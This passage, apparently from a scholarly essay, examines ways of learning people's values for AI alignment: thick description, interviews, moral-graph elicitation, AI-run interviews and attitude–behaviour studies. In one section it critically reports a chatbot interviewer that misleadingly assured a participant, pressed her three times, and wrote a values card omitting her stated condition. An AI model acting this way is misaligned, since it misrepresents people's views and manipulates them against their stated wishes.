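He could also ask her, but her answer would not settle everything. Geertz insists that culture is public. Nobody can wink without knowing what counts as a wink, and the signal fails if the friend takes it for a twitch. Similarly, asking the family first shows deference only where people see consulting the elders as respectful. Another family might think the daughter was avoiding her responsibility. Two users who follow Reply B word for word could therefore be doing quite different things, and an annotator can speak only for the families she knows.

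### Choosing between interpretations

A developer can gather more evidence about an annotator's preferences by showing another pair of replies, but nobody can repeat the sheep raid. Harrison's encyclopedia entry *Thick Description* describes two groups of critics who object to how Geertz reaches his conclusions. One group, which includes Marvin Harris and Paul Shankman, who also checked Freeman's claims about Samoa, wants anthropology to be more scientific. They think thick description lacks any systematic method of analysis, so almost any interpretation is acceptable. The other group accepts interpretation but finds Geertz's version unsatisfactory. Vincent Crapanzano, for example, thinks Geertz's explanations are too neat for the contradictions of real life and that he gives too little evidence for them.

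The sheep raid shows what Crapanzano means. Geertz writes that the French imprisoned Cohen because they were anxious to show who was in charge. The informant said only that the French could not believe Cohen's story and accused him of spying. Perhaps they really suspected a man who had come back alive from rebel territory with 500 sheep. The story fits both interpretations, though the captain's letters might show which is right.

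Geertz thought that interpretive scholars too often present their conclusions as something a reader either sees or does not, and that this "just will not do" in a field that calls itself a science. He also denied that coherence is enough to make an interpretation good, since nothing is as coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story. He compared cultural interpretation to medical diagnosis. A doctor decides that a patient has measles rather than predicting it, and an anthropologist likewise interprets events after they happen. But her ideas must also make sense of new cases, and anthropologists drop them when they stop being useful.

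That is a real test, though a slow and weak one. Geertz admits in a footnote that evidence seldom decisively disproves such ideas, and that they often survive long after most people have lost interest in them. The test also applies to general ideas, such as his view that conflict arises when people apply familiar customs in unusual situations, and would not tell us why the French imprisoned Cohen. For a single act, it seems better to ask what each interpretation rules out, as in the tests of the annotator's click, and then look for evidence of it. Historians do this with letters and court records, and a fieldworker can do it by staying to see what happens next.

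Crapanzano's complaint about neatness also applies to the way Geertz writes about groups. An anthropologist who says that an act meant one thing to "the Berbers" and another to "the French" makes it sound as if everyone in each group agreed. Geertz has a partial answer to this. The sheep raid went wrong because people in the same place did not share the same meanings, so he can hardly have thought that everyone in a society does. He also called the idea that a typical village contains the essence of a nation "palpable nonsense", and said that anthropologists study in villages rather than study villages.

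But he says little about disagreement within each group, although his story contains some. The captain privately let Cohen go on an expedition that French policy prohibited, and the French then punished Cohen for it. The table above leaves out this disagreement because it gives the French a single value. Someone who had interviewed only Mrs. Kim's family might similarly conclude that Korean Americans want families to conceal cancer, although nearly half of those Blackhall and colleagues surveyed did not.

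### Coding 94 papers as thick or thin

To find out whether AI developers use thick or thin accounts of values, researchers need to agree on what counts as thick or thin. Smart and colleagues asked whether developers' accounts were thick or thin, among other questions, in their review of the alignment literature. They started with four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They worked down from the most cited and kept 94 that were about value alignment. Two of five co-authors read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

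| Finding | Share | How often coders agreed on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% |
| Does not say which people's values it means | 91% | 80.1% |
| Describes values thinly | 66% | 52.8% |
| Describes values thickly | 3% | 52.8% (same question) |

Agreement of 52.8% is about what two coders would reach by chance. If each labelled papers at random, calling 66% thin, 3% thick and 31% unclear, they would agree on 0.66² + 0.03² + 0.31², or 53%, of papers. Two statistics that correct for chance are also low. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.073 for this question and the average Cohen's kappa is 0.239, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

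This casts more doubt on the 66% than on the 3%. Because the coders rarely answered "thick", most of their disagreements must have been over whether a paper was thin or unclear. So probably few of these papers describe values thickly, but nobody can say with much confidence how many describe them thinly.

The coders mostly agreed on the 82% figure, but they found the papers by following citations from research on human feedback, where preferences are the standard kind of data. A sample that started from work on machine ethics or law might have produced a lower figure.

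Smart and colleagues respond to the low agreement by saying they do not claim to have made an objective survey, and that coders with different backgrounds are not interchangeable. That is a good defence of a close reading but a weaker one of percentages, which readers will naturally take as measurements.

The wording of the question may be partly to blame. The coders had to call a paper thin if its view of values was "entirely instrumental, evaluative and calculative", and thick if it was descriptive and situated in a society, but a paper can meet parts of both definitions. One of the 94 papers describes a model trained on Chinese laws and texts about morality, which ties the model to a particular society, but it can still be calculative. In addition, Ryle used the terms for descriptions of particular acts, which many technical papers do not contain.

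Coders might agree more often on narrower questions. Geertz lists five defining features of a wink: it is deliberate, directed at someone in particular, meant to send a particular message, made according to an established code, and done without the rest of the company knowing. A coder could check whether an account of the father's illness covers similar points, such as whom the daughter is addressing, what she wants them to understand, what custom she relies on, and who is not supposed to notice. Two coders could probably agree on whether an account includes each of these, but they could not tell from the text alone whether the account was true.

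### Calls for thicker alignment

Several scholars think AI developers should use thick description. In a 2023 keynote at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, the sociologist Alondra Nelson called for "thick alignment". Smart and colleagues quote her remark "It's values all the way down", which seems to echo Geertz's story about a man who believes the world rests on an endless stack of turtles. *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (2025) makes a similar complaint in its title.

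Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, takes Nelson to mean that developers should study context to learn how values emerge and what they signify. In thin alignment, by contrast, developers optimise for people's behaviour without its context. Schmer-Galunder illustrates the difference with Geertz's work on cockfights in Bali, where a man might bet a large part of his annual income at even odds. A researcher who inferred what the man valued from his bets alone would probably conclude that he loved risk or chose badly. In Geertz's interpretation, the man is standing by his allies and protecting his reputation, and the money matters because losing it would hurt.

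Schmer-Galunder acknowledges that anthropology has limits. Fieldwork of one to three years is impractical for most AI developers, and anthropologists spent decades classifying colonised peoples in categories those peoples had not chosen. *Culture in the Code* compares AI researchers to anthropologists in 1920, confident in their methods and largely unaware of their effects on the people they describe. Schmer-Galunder therefore wants affected communities to have more control over how others interpret them.

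*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around the cost of fieldwork. It starts from the political scientist James Scott's idea of legibility, which holds that a large institution can act only on information it can process, usually standardised numbers. A music service records which songs a listener skips, but not whether she is working or with friends, or whether she likes a song for its words or its beat. Better numbers would not solve the problem, because standardisation removes the context that gives an act its meaning.

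People have always been able to describe that context in words, but institutions could not employ enough anthropologists and literary critics to do it for millions of cases. Kommers and colleagues argue that language models could now do part of this work and so make cultural context legible at scale. They suggest starting with qualitative coding, in which a researcher defines a theme in words and scores how strongly it appears in each text, for example from 0 to 3. A language model would write new themes for each situation and score the texts against them. Professional human coders would check its work by coding a sample of the same texts.

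### Checking a model's interpretation

Language models can write plausible interpretations. A model might read the daughter's message about her father and write that she is torn between honesty and respect for her uncle, and professional coders might agree. Their agreement would show that the model reads such messages as trained coders do, but not that the daughter is torn. She may have decided weeks ago to tell her father and only want help with the wording. If the coders and the model have learned the same ideas about families like hers, they will make the same mistakes about her.

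Kommers and colleagues would accept part of this. They write that scholars' judgements must be grounded in the lived experience of the people they are trying to understand, and that neither kind of knowledge should take priority. Yet in the check they describe, the model's work goes to professional coders, not to those people. They also acknowledge that their approach could impose one cultural standard where it does not belong, and that this would be harder to notice than a crude number.

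An ethnographer who lives with a family discovers many of her mistakes because people correct her or react in ways she did not expect. A language model that only reads text gets no such correction unless its developers arrange it. This is a reason to check the model's interpretations with the people concerned, even though ethnographers have often published their own without doing so.

Developers could show people a model's description of something they did, mixed with three plausible alternatives, and ask which fits best. If the model's descriptions were no better than the others, about 25 out of 100 people would pick them. If 40 did, that would be strong evidence that the model had understood something. The participants could then correct the descriptions, and the developers could test whether the corrected versions predicted their choices in new cases.

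This check would be imperfect because people may pick the most flattering description, and some do not know why they acted as they did. The daughter and her uncle might also choose different descriptions of the same silence. On Geertz's account of the sheep raid, we should expect such differences when two people take part in the same event, though a developer who wanted a single answer might treat them as an error.

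If the model gives the daughter's message a 2 for respect and a 2 for fear, the scores do not show whether she is afraid of her uncle or for her father. A company that kept only the scores would lose the thick description and be left with a thin one. To avoid this, it would have to store the written interpretations too, and use them when it trained or evaluated its systems. But detailed records of why families keep secrets would also be valuable to anyone who wanted to harm those families. Kommers and colleagues themselves warn that a state could use automated interpretation of personal data to police what its citizens think.

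## Interviews that ask people what matters to them and why

If a developer asked an annotator why she chose Reply B, she would probably say that it seemed more respectful, which explains very little. People tend to answer "why" questions briefly and in general terms, partly because "why" sounds like a request for justification. Researchers have developed several ways of asking that draw out fuller answers.

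### Three ways of asking

In *The Ethnographic Interview* (1979), the anthropologist James Spradley treats the interviewee as a teacher. The interviewer starts with descriptive questions, which get the interviewee talking in their own words, and notes the terms they use. The interviewer then asks structural questions to learn what each term covers, and contrast questions to learn how the terms differ. Over several meetings, the interviewer maps the categories a group thinks in. A family might, for example, distinguish sharply between not telling and lying, which a survey on disclosure could easily treat as the same thing.

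Laddering comes from clinical psychology and market research. The interviewer picks a feature that made someone prefer one option, asks why it matters, and then keeps asking why each answer matters. After a few steps, people usually reach something they value for its own sake and can't explain any further.

The French psychologist Pierre Vermersch developed the explicitation interview, which Claire Petitmengin and others extended as the micro-phenomenological interview. The interviewer helps someone return in memory to one particular moment and describe what she saw, felt and did. Whenever she starts to generalise or justify herself, the interviewer leads her back to the moment.

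| Type of question | Example | What it is built to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Could you take me through the day your family got the results? | Events, in the person's own words |
| Structural | What kinds of things do families keep from someone who is ill? | The categories people use |
| Contrast | What is the difference between not telling him and lying to him? | The distinctions between those categories |
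| Laddering | Why does it matter to you that B asks about the family? And why is that important? | The steps from a feature to a value |
| Micro-phenomenological | You are at his bedside and he looks up. What do you notice? | How one moment unfolded |

### An invented interview

Suppose an interviewer spends 40 minutes with the annotator who chose B. The interviewer asks about a time when someone in her family was seriously ill, and she describes her grandmother's cancer. An uncle took the doctor into the corridor, and for four months nobody at home said the word "cancer". The family also hid the price of the drugs. The interviewer asks how hiding the price differed from hiding the illness. The annotator says they hid the price because her grandmother would have refused treatment if she had known it, and they hid the illness so that she could go on running the house.

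The interviewer then ladders, asking why each answer matters. Running the house mattered because everyone still brought her their problems, and that mattered because "she was still somebody, not a patient". This reason for choosing B has little to do with the authority of elders, which a developer might have guessed was the reason.

The interviewer then asks whether she would want the same for an old woman who lived alone. She thinks about it and says no, because somebody has to be there to carry the secret, a condition she hadn't given before.

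Finally, the interviewer asks the annotator when she came closest to telling. She remembers standing in the kitchen doorway one evening. When the interviewer takes her back to that moment, she says that her grandmother turned off the tap, began "This thing I have", and then asked about the rice instead. The annotator was holding her breath and had already decided to tell the truth. She says you can't lie if someone asks you outright.

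The interview has turned her click into something like a rule with an exception. She thinks the family should decide, so that the father keeps his place in it, as long as someone is there to look after him and he hasn't asked outright. If the daughter had written that her father asked her last night whether he was dying, the annotator would presumably want Reply A. The developer could test this with one more comparison.

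### What an interview is evidence of

Not all parts of an interview are equally trustworthy. *Interviews and Inference* (Tavory, 2020) compares an interview to a window onto the rest of someone's life, which can be open, closed or made of glass that distorts the view. Researchers should decide which of these applies to each passage of a transcript.

| Window | Passage from the invented interview | What a researcher may infer |
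|---|---|---|
| Open | The uncle took the doctor into the corridor | It probably happened much as she says |
| Refracted | Her grandmother was "still somebody" | People around her find this way of talking about illness natural, though she might put it differently to her uncle |
| Closed | An old woman living alone should be told | Perhaps nothing, if she had never had to think about it |

According to Tavory, people's accounts of how, when and with whom something happened are fairly dependable if the interviewer allows for three biases. People leave out what would embarrass them. They make themselves the main character because the interview is about them, although in this case the uncle made the decision. They also tell the story as if it had to end as it did, unless someone asks about the near misses, such as the evening in the kitchen.

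Tavory's example of a closed window is a survey that asks how many dollars someone would pay to protect a national park. Most people have never thought about parks that way, and they give a figure because the interviewer is waiting for one. The annotator may have come up with her condition about the old woman in the same way. It resembles the constructed preferences that Ghafouri and colleagues found in ratings, but in a transcript it reads like everything else she said.

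The annotator's claim that you can't lie to someone who asks outright is also a prediction about her own behaviour. Tavory cites a review that found an average correlation of 0.52 between people's attitudes and their later behaviour, so attitudes account for about 27% of the variation in what people do. He adds that what people say can also change what happens, because others hear it and act on it. If the annotator has told her relatives that she would never lie to her grandmother's face, they may keep her out of the room when the question seems likely to come up. Her prediction would then hold without ever being tested, so an interviewer should ask who else has heard her make it.

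People can also be sincere and wrong about their reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. In a later experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. About four times in five, they didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they had not made. Some people may have no reason ready, as the sociologist Stephen Vaisey found with teenagers who could not state their moral principles.

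How interviewers ask seems to matter. Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs in 2013, but for some choices an expert first guided people through a detailed description of how they had chosen. With this help, they noticed the swap 80% of the time. These interviews took place just after the choice, so the result doesn't show that the method would work as well for recalling a conversation in a kitchen years ago.

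### Values cards

Skilled interviewers are scarce, and in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot instead. They call their method Moral Graph Elicitation. It starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are the criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend might want one that is open and one that allows an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

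The researchers describe each value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, because they think single words are too vague. "Honesty", for example, could mean watching for weak points in one's evidence, for phrases the listener might misread, or for a feeling that one's words seem false.

Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and someone asking what weapons the 6 January rioters used. GPT-4 asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule protected, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so. It then wrote a values card with a title, a short instruction and a list of things to attend to. The interviews produced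 a card for 97% of participants.

In the published transcript of one chatbot interview, the participant first answered that abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she wrote that in college she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, but that her faith had since matured. A forced-choice question about abortion would have recorded her present opinion but not this history.

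But the chatbot also suggested answers that she hadn't offered herself. It asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she replied that it did both. Its card, "Religious Adherence", instructed ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She agreed to this only for Christian users, because encouraging people in other faiths would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users and asked again, and she said no. When it asked a third time, she accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her and ended the interview.

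The card in the transcript leaves out her condition and describes an even-handed approach to religions, which she had rejected twice. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading, since her value went into a shared graph meant to guide a model's behaviour towards everyone. Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success because it moved her from a slogan to something more personal. Although it did, a human interviewer who heard the same condition three times would probably have written it down.

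### Which value is wiser

The next step is to decide which values should guide the model. Klingefjord and colleagues reject a simple vote because it would favour the average view over the wisest. They count one value as wiser than a second if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, for instance because the first makes clear what really mattered.

GPT-4 looks for pairs of values that might be related in this way and writes a story about a person who moves from one to the other. In a story about parenting, someone who valued discipline comes to value curiosity after realising that both serve a sense of achievement but curiosity serves it better. Participants read three such stories and say whether each person became wiser. If most say the person did, the graph gains an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context.

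PageRank, an algorithm Google used to rank web pages, then passes credit along the arrows. Suppose participants in the father's case judge openness wiser than sparing him, and asking how much he wants to know wiser than openness. With its usual settings, PageRank gives sparing him 18% of the credit, openness 34% and asking 47%. Openness and asking each won one comparison, but asking gets more credit because openness passes on part of what it received from sparing him.

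The trial involved 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, who took a median of 15 minutes. It produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly, even if others had ranked a different one above it. Among people who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of 60 conversations. As more judgements came in, it rose to the top by PageRank but slipped slightly by direct votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can identify relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance, though the evidence comes from one value in one scenario.

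The agreement between participants is harder to interpret. They judged only changes that GPT-4 had proposed, in stories it had written to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could have tested this by showing half the participants the reverse story, in which a parent learns to value discipline over curiosity. If most of those readers also saw a gain in wisdom, the arrow would be weak evidence that one value is wiser than the other. The arrows also cover few of the possible conflicts, since 100 arrows can link less than 3% of the 3,570 pairs among 85 values.

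It also doesn't prove much that people recognised themselves in their cards. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, told each it was their own, and they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average. *AI and My Values* (2026) describes a stricter check for values that a language model extracts from someone's casual conversations. Participants rated how much unlabelled responses to five scenarios were "like me". Some responses came from a persona based on their own conversations and others from a persona with opposite values. If participants rated both about equally, the extracted values would be of little use.

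In 2024, Klingefjord and two colleagues were training a model on a larger moral graph and did not yet know whether users would prefer it. All three later helped write *Full-Stack Alignment*, which still describes such models of value as mostly theoretical. Chatbot interviews are now much more widely used than moral graphs.

### What people mean by truthfulness

Researchers can also ask everyone one open question, which takes less work than interviewing them. The people who rated answers for the PRISM dataset also wrote two to five sentences on how an AI should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 of these statements, from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the statements, and every other value came up in less than a quarter.

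Those who explained what they meant by truth had different standards. Some wanted to hear all sides of a question so they could make up their own minds. Others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned peer review or fact-checking. A few wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect. An assistant can't always satisfy all of them. If it gives only the expert consensus on vaccines, some users will see that as truthfulness and others as censorship.

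Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call these meanings "potentially incompatible", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Most people who asked for truth used only a word like "factual" or "accurate", so the analysis can't show how many hold each view. An interviewer would have asked them what makes an answer accurate.

The statements contain conditions that a pairwise comparison would miss. One person wrote that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". The question had encouraged such conditions by mentioning that people might want different behaviour for professional help and for storytelling, and many answers used those examples. People also disagreed about human-like behaviour. Of the 229 who mentioned it, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it.

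Leaving a value out of such a short answer is little evidence that a person doesn't hold it. Only one of the 1,500 mentioned honouring elders, and nobody mentioned forgiveness or self-respect. Many of them would surely have mentioned elders if they had read the daughter's message, but the question was about AI in general, and the average answer was 40 words long. Sorting the answers also depended partly on judgement. Two people who independently coded the same sample reached moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.49).

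### Interviews run by AI

An AI interviewer can reach as many people as a survey and ask them follow-up questions. Anthropic (2025) tested one on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative fields. Claude drafted an interview plan, which researchers edited, and then interviewed each person by text for 10 to 15 minutes about using AI at work. Researchers then analysed the transcripts with Claude's help.

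Almost 98% of participants rated their satisfaction with the interviews at 5 or more out of 7, and 97% felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts. But *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a report on two smaller studies, warns against treating participants' acceptance as evidence that an AI's interviews are as rich or faithful as a human's. Anthropic had recruited its participants through platforms for paid online work, and people recruited this way may be reluctant to criticise a company's product when that product is interviewing them.

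Their answers also differed from the company's usage records. In the interviews, 65% of participants said AI mainly helped them with a task rather than doing it for them, but only 47% of tasks in records of Claude conversations fitted that description. Anthropic notes that the two groups may have differed, and that users may rework Claude's output after a conversation ends. The first figure is also a share of participants and the second a share of tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone misdescribed their work. For sessions completed after 23 March 2026, a notice from Anthropic lets the company combine interview answers with aggregated summaries of the same people's use of Claude, which should allow a closer comparison.

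Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports on a much larger study. During one week in December 2025, 80,508 Claude users took part, across 159 countries and 70 languages. Claude asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, then what that would make possible. The second question, a step of laddering, led many people who began with productivity to a different answer. For example, a wish to automate emails became a wish for more time with family. Claude then sorted the answers, putting 19% of people under professional excellence and 11% under free time.

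These people may have wanted time with family all along, or they may have said so because it sounded like a worthy answer. Asking what an empty inbox would make possible encourages people to name something worthier than the empty inbox itself, and few would tell an interviewer that they wanted the time for television. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to find out what people do with the hours they save.

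The interviews also showed that the same person can have both hopes and fears about AI. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on it. Anthropic points out that the interview asked about hopes before fears, and that everyone in the sample already used Claude. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who have tried AI and given it up, or never wanted it.

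Only a small experiment has compared AI and human interviewers. Rogers and Carlsen (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a typed interview with either a trained but non-expert person or a small open-weight model. Both kinds of interview took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions, and the students it interviewed wrote about 65% more. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, perhaps because it feels less rude to ignore a machine.

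More text is not necessarily better evidence. *AInterviewer* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports how specific the answers were on a five-point scale. They averaged 3.8 with human interviewers and 3.5 with the AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 20 students in each group, only a large difference would have been. Today's leading models would probably interview better than this one, which had only 7 billion parameters, but the human interviewers were not experts either.

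Interviews favour people who can put their values into words, whoever asks the questions. In the PRISM statements, people with graduate degrees were about 11 percentage points more likely to ask for truthfulness. They may care about it more, or they may find it easier to write about principles. Martita, the grandmother in Santiago, expressed her values mostly through routine, which a 15-minute chat could easily have missed. Moral Graph Elicitation reduces part of this advantage because GPT-4 writes every card in the same fluent style, so voters can't tell who struggled to explain themselves. But GPT-4 has to make up more of the card when a participant says less.

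## Studies that use two methods on the same question

Interviews and surveys both record what people say. Some researchers have also recorded what the same people, or people like them, later did. Others have surveyed a group and then interviewed some of its members about the answers. Their results show when the choices people make in a study are a good guide to how they act, and what else those choices might be evidence of when they aren't.

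### The couple at the hotel desk

In the early 1930s, the American sociologist Richard LaPiere drove across the United States twice with a young Chinese student and his wife. Prejudice against Chinese people was open and common, and he expected trouble finding rooms. Where possible, he dealt with the luggage while his friends went in to ask for a room. He reports in *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934) that they tried 67 places to stay and 184 restaurants, and that only one of the 251 turned them away.

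Six months later, he posted the owners a questionnaire asking whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 who replied, 118 (92%) said no, nine said it would depend on the circumstances, and one said yes. Retellings often leave out the nearly half of owners who never replied. But even if all of them would have said yes, 47% of the places would have refused the couple on paper, compared with the 0.4% that did so in person.

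Many psychologists have taken the study as proof that attitudes don't guide behaviour. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that this misreads LaPiere. He used "attitude" to mean a tendency to act in a certain way, so the journey was his evidence of the owners' attitudes, and it discredited the questionnaire. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, quotes LaPiere's complaint that the attitudes researchers measure are "seldom more than a verbal response to a symbolic situation".

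The owners who read the letter reacted only to a phrase, while the clerks at the desk saw a polite, well-dressed couple with good English and a white companion. Different people may also have answered the letter and worked at the desk. LaPiere could not separate these explanations, because he had no white couple for comparison and did not vary who went in first. His study was therefore not a field experiment, in which researchers change one thing at random and measure the effect. It was not ethnography either, since he stayed in each place only for a meal or a night. *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010) credits him with opening social psychology to field studies, but points out that nobody could repeat his study today. American law has banned such refusals since 1964, and few owners would now admit to one in writing.

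### What employers in Milwaukee said about Chad

LaPiere's owners behaved better than their answers suggested, but employers in a later Milwaukee study behaved worse than theirs. In this field experiment, known as an audit, the sociologist Devah Pager sent pairs of young men to apply for 350 entry-level jobs. White pairs applied for 150 of the jobs and black pairs for 200. The men had similar invented qualifications, and Pager randomly assigned a drug conviction to one man in each pair.

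Some months later, a telephone survey asked the same employers about a 23-year-old called Chad, who had good references and had just served 12 months in prison for a drug felony. Some heard that Chad was white and others that he was black. About half of the employers took part. Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared the two sets of results in *Walking the Talk?* (2005).

| Applicant | Called back, no record | Called back, with a record | Employers who said they were likely to hire Chad |
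|---|---|---|---|
| White | 34% | 17% | Over 60% |
| Black | 14% | 5% | Over 60% |

*Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) contrasts the 61.7% of employers who said they were willing to hire a black ex-offender with a callback rate of 14.7%. The 14.7% figure seems to be a mistake. Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim* and Brauer, Day and Hammond's *Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?* both give 5%, and 14% was the rate for black applicants without a record.

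Part of the gap between 62% and 5% comes from comparing different things, though it looks like hypocrisy. Even white men with no record got a callback only a third of the time, because employers had other applicants to choose from, whereas Chad had no competition in the survey. An employer could have been willing to hire him and still have called someone else.

Competition can't explain the results on race as easily. In the survey, Chad's race made no difference. In the audit, white men with a record got more than three times as many callbacks as black men with one. Anyone relying only on the survey would have concluded that Milwaukee's employers treated black and white ex-offenders alike.

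Pager and Quillian also checked whether the individual employers who sounded more willing were the ones who called. They had both kinds of data for 156 employers and found almost no correlation (0.012). Many researchers have cited this as evidence that what people say in surveys is unrelated to what they do.

Brauer and colleagues show that the data are too sparse for that. Only 11 of the 156 employers had called back the applicant with a record. The published correlation implies that seven of these were among the 96 willing employers and four among the 60 unwilling ones, so one or two more or fewer calls would have changed the result. The researchers calculated that a study of this size would miss a strong connection between survey answers and callbacks, if there was one, between 34% and 78% of the time, depending on how they grouped the answers.

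Brauer and colleagues then estimated the probability that the more willing employers called back more often. It was 52% with Pager and Quillian's grouping, which combined "somewhat likely" with "very likely", and between 76% and 81% with three other groupings. Neither result establishes a strong connection. With Pager and Quillian's grouping, the estimated probability of a strong connection was only 3%, though Brauer and colleagues warn against relying on such estimates from so few callbacks.

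A survey can therefore be wrong about how many people will do something but right about which people are more likely to do it. It might also identify which features of a case influence people, such as an applicant's race. The Milwaukee survey poorly predicted the number of callbacks and missed the influence of race. It remains unknown whether it identified the more willing employers.

### A dry town in Kansas

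Neither LaPiere nor Pager could see much of the lives of the people they tested. The sociologist Charles Warriner described his fieldwork in a small rural Kansas community in *The Nature and Functions of Official Morality* (1958). Residents said publicly that drinking alcohol was wrong and voted to keep the town officially dry, but many of them drank moderately at home.

Of these three studies, only Warriner's is ethnography. A questionnaire would presumably have shown that the town opposed drinking, while a count of empty bottles would have suggested the opposite. Warriner thought the residents meant what they said, as members of a community that wanted its public conduct to meet a shared standard. The vote supports him because it was also conduct and it matched what residents said, although their drinking at home did not.

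Some of Warriner's contemporaries reached similar conclusions. Lois Dean compared factory workers' attendance at union meetings with their own reports and found that the workers exaggerated. She suspected that they had unconsciously answered a different question, such as how often they pictured themselves attending or how often they ought to attend. If so, their answers were quite good evidence of a value, though poor evidence of attendance. John Dean and William Foote Whyte describe a young housewife who told an interviewer that she believed in careful budgeting, then went shopping with a friend she felt competitive with and bought a dress that was over her budget. They saw no point in asking which was her real attitude, because the interview and the shop were different situations.

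### The attitudinal fallacy

Jerolmack and Khan built on this older work. They define the attitudinal fallacy as "the error of inferring situated behavior from verbal accounts", and they think sociologists commit it routinely. They start from the idea that people work out what to do together, in response to whoever else is present. Researchers usually interview or survey people alone, to get their private opinions. But being questioned alone is another situation with its own pressures, so anyone who uses the answers to predict behavior elsewhere has to show that the two situations are alike.

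Jerolmack and Khan group interviews with surveys, because both collect people's accounts, and ethnography with audits and experiments, because all three observe behaviour. Textbooks instead group interviews with ethnography, as qualitative methods.

They criticize *Habits of the Heart* (1985), a famous study of American individualism based largely on interviews. The book reports that a man it calls Brian could give only a weak moral justification for his new commitment to his family, and concludes that the commitment itself was precarious. But the researchers had not watched Brian with his family, and he may have been better at being a father than at explaining his commitment.

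In Annette Lareau's *Unequal Childhoods* (2003), working-class and middle-class mothers expressed similar beliefs about raising children when interviewed, but researchers who observed the families at home saw large differences. Middle-class parents filled their children's time with lessons and organised sport, and reasoned with them. Working-class parents gave firmer orders but left children freer to organise their own play. Parents took these habits so much for granted that they rarely mentioned them. A survey that asked both groups to choose between statements about good parenting would probably have missed the differences too.

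Fieldworkers can also test the reasons people give. Alice Goffman spent six years with young black men in a poor neighbourhood of Philadelphia, many of whom were wanted on arrest warrants. A man she calls Mike missed Parents' Day at his son's school and said he was afraid the police would pick him up there. Once he had paid the school fees he owed, he went proudly to a parent–teacher conference. Goffman concluded that he had stayed away because he was ashamed of the debt. The police did arrest men in such places, so the warrant gave him an excuse nobody would question. Critics later disputed parts of her book on this fieldwork, and she had destroyed her notes to protect the people in them, so outsiders can't check what she saw.

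Even a perfect record of the episode could be interpreted another way. Mike may have feared the police less on the second occasion, or cared more about that meeting. Jerolmack and Khan accept that ethnography may not definitively explain why people act, and that it is hard to generalise from. They also accept that what people say sometimes predicts what they do. In studies of voting, for example, the two can correlate as highly as 0.85.

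### The replies

Jerolmack and Khan had criticised Stephen Vaisey's survey research. He replied in *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy* (2014), whose subtitle calls for many methods. Brauer and colleagues cite his reply and a review by Glasman and Albarracín for the finding that attitudes and behaviour often correlate at above 0.5. An earlier review by Stephen Kraus supports a lower average correlation, about 0.38.

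Suppose half of a group say they favour doing something, and half of the group later do it. With a correlation of 0.52, 76% of those in favour do it, compared with 24% of the others. With a correlation of 0.38, the figures are 69% and 31%. Either correlation would make a survey useful for planning for thousands of people, but predictions about what one person will do would often be wrong.

These averages weaken Jerolmack and Khan's argument, especially since the Milwaukee study was one of their main examples. Evidence is still needed in each case, because the averages mix questions that predicted behaviour very well with questions that predicted hardly anything, and a researcher with a new questionnaire does not know in advance which kind its questions are.

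Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, think the dispute should focus on what each method is suited for rather than on whether attitudes match behaviour. In their own interviews, they were less interested in describing individuals than in how institutions, social categories and status hierarchies organise people's experience. Allison Pugh's *What good are interviews for thinking about culture?* (2013) had already defended long interviews against researchers such as Vaisey. Jerolmack and Khan themselves quote her view that interviews reveal an "emotional landscape of desire, morality, and expectations".

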